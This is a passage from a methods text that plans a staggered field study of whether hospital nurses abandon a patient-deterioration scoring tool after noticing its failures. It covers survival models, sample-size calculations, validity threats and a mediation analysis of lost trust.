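A field study could test whether operators behave the same way at work. Researchers could compare two versions of the deterioration software in 22 hospital wards. One version would score every patient. The other would withhold scores from patients unlike those in its development data and tell the nurse why. Both designs are reasonable, since a missing score can also cause problems. The comparison would vary how visibly the software fails without requiring anyone to deliberately introduce errors.

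In a staged rollout, wards start at different times, in random order. Two wards could start every fortnight, one with each version, so the last pair would start 20 weeks after the first. Some nurses would then be new to the software while others already had months of experience. This would let the researchers separate the effect of time spent using the software from that of events that affect every ward at once, such as a winter with many flu patients.

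The software would log every patient for whom a nurse could have consulted it, whether she consulted it, and what she did next. Reviewers would compare its scores with patients' outcomes to find failures, including low scores for patients who then deteriorated, and record which nurses learnt of each failure and when. Researchers could also check whether nurses were more likely to stop using the software in the weeks after failures that nobody noticed. If they were, the likely cause would be something else about those weeks, such as sicker patients.

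Some nurses will still be using the software when the study ends, so nobody will know when they would have stopped. Survival models, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can include such people. For each week, the model estimates

h = operators who stop in the week ÷ operators still using the tool at its start

If the weekly chance of stopping, h, stays the same, the share of operators still using the tool after 12 weeks is (1 − h)¹². A rate of 2 per cent leaves 0.98¹², or 78 per cent, and a rate of 5 per cent leaves 0.95¹², or 54 per cent. In practice the rate might be highest in the first few weeks, so the model should allow it to change:

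log odds of stopping in a week = baseline for that week + b₁ × version + b₂ × noticed failures + b₃ × workload + ward effect

Each coefficient b measures how much a factor raises or lowers the odds of stopping when the other factors stay the same. A coefficient of about 0.95 multiplies the odds by 2.6, which raises the chance of stopping in a given week from 2 to 5 per cent.

A standard formula gives the number of operators needed in each group to compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

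n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 applies at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 78 and 54 per cent still using the tool, n is about 55.

That figure assumes that operators decide independently. Nurses on the same ward do not, because they share a manager and hear the same complaints. The intraclass correlation measures how alike people at the same site are, from 0 (no more alike than people at different sites) to 1 (identical). With m operators at each site and an intraclass correlation of r, the study needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many people. If each site has ten operators and the correlation is 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many, or about 105 in each group.

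| Weekly stopping rates | Still using after 12 weeks | Needed per group if independent | Needed per group in sites of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 5% | 78% and 54% | 55 | 105 |
| 2% and 4% | 78% and 61% | 108 | 205 |
| 2% and 3% | 78% and 69% | about 360 | about 690 |

The 22 wards would provide 110 nurses for each version, which is enough to detect only the largest of these differences. If the intraclass correlation were 0.3, even that difference would require about 200 nurses per group. A longer study would need fewer participants because more of them would stop using the tool. After 26 weeks, the same weekly stopping rates of 2 and 5 per cent would leave 59 and 26 per cent still using it, and about 32 independent operators per group would be enough to detect the difference.

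### Threats to such a study

Compulsory use can hide abandonment, as in the earlier example of the night nurse. Researchers should run the study where nurses are free to ignore the scores, or at least analyse compulsory and voluntary use separately.

Dropout can distort the results in two ways. Nurses may stop using the software because they change jobs or because their manager cancels the ward's licence. The analysis should count these cases separately from nurses' own decisions to stop using it. Nurses who have lost trust may also be less willing to fill in questionnaires about trust, so the average among those who still answer would overstate how much nurses trust the software. The software would still log their use, so researchers could check whether nurses who stop answering also stop using it.

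Failures may be more frequent on busy days, when nurses have less time for the software anyway. Researchers could partly control for this by recording the number of patients per nurse and comparing each nurse's use of the software across equally busy weeks.

Laboratory volunteers differ from operators in what they know and what they stand to lose. Cohen and colleagues, who discuss decision support tools including military ones, point out that researchers cannot realistically or ethically recreate the risks of war in a laboratory. A sensible compromise is to run a smaller version of the equal-accuracy experiment with professionals in a simulator, and check whether the groups differ in the same direction as they did among volunteers.

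Planting failures in live work would be unethical if it put patients at risk, so researchers should study the failures that occur there anyway. They can plant failures in a simulator, or replay old cases with altered scores, and tell participants afterwards. Withholding correct answers that nurses would normally receive would also be wrong. A study could instead add feedback where there is none, for example by telling nurses on randomly chosen wards what happened to patients after they left the ward.

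### Testing whether trust carries the effect

Failures could make nurses more likely to stop using the tool for reasons other than lost trust. Mediation analysis, a statistical method, estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case lost trust. It requires measurements in the right order, such as failures during week 3, trust at the end of that week, and decisions to stop in week 4.

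Suppose noticed failures raise the weekly chance that a nurse stops using the tool from 2 to 5 per cent and lower trust by 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. Suppose that, among nurses who have seen the same failures, each point of lost trust raises the chance of stopping by 1.4 percentage points. Lost trust then accounts for about 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 of the 3 percentage points. The remaining 0.9 would come from other effects of the failures, such as the time nurses spend checking scores.

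This calculation is reliable only if nothing else affects both trust and stopping. A nurse who is short of time may rate the software lower and be more likely to stop using it, and researchers would then wrongly attribute her decision to distrust. They should therefore measure workload and perceived usefulness as well as trust, because they can adjust statistically only for what they have measured. Randomly assigning versions to wards does not solve the problem, because it does not randomise trust.

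A stronger test would separately change the nurses' trust and the extra work that failures cause them. Researchers could randomly assign wards to four groups. In the first, an extra member of staff would check doubtful scores, so that failures no longer took up the nurses' time. In the second, the nurses would receive an accurate record of the software's performance, which might restore their trust without saving them work. The third group would get both, and the fourth neither. This design would separate the effect of lost confidence from that of extra work, which the Ericsson engineers who asked the developers to stop the automatic assignments experienced at the same time.

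Several results would count against the trust explanation. If the extra member of staff kept nurses using the software even though their trust stayed low, the burden of failures would matter more than distrust. If the performance record restored trust but nurses continued to stop using the software at the same rate, low trust would be unlikely to be the main cause. The explanation would also be weaker if nurses whose trust held steady after a failure stopped as often as those whose trust fell, or if trust usually fell only after a nurse had stopped.

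The researchers should decide beforehand what effect would be too small to matter, for example half a percentage point in the weekly chance that a user stops using the software. If the data ruled out anything larger, they could reject the trust explanation for that software. A result that is not statistically significant would not be enough to reject it, because a small study can miss a real effect.
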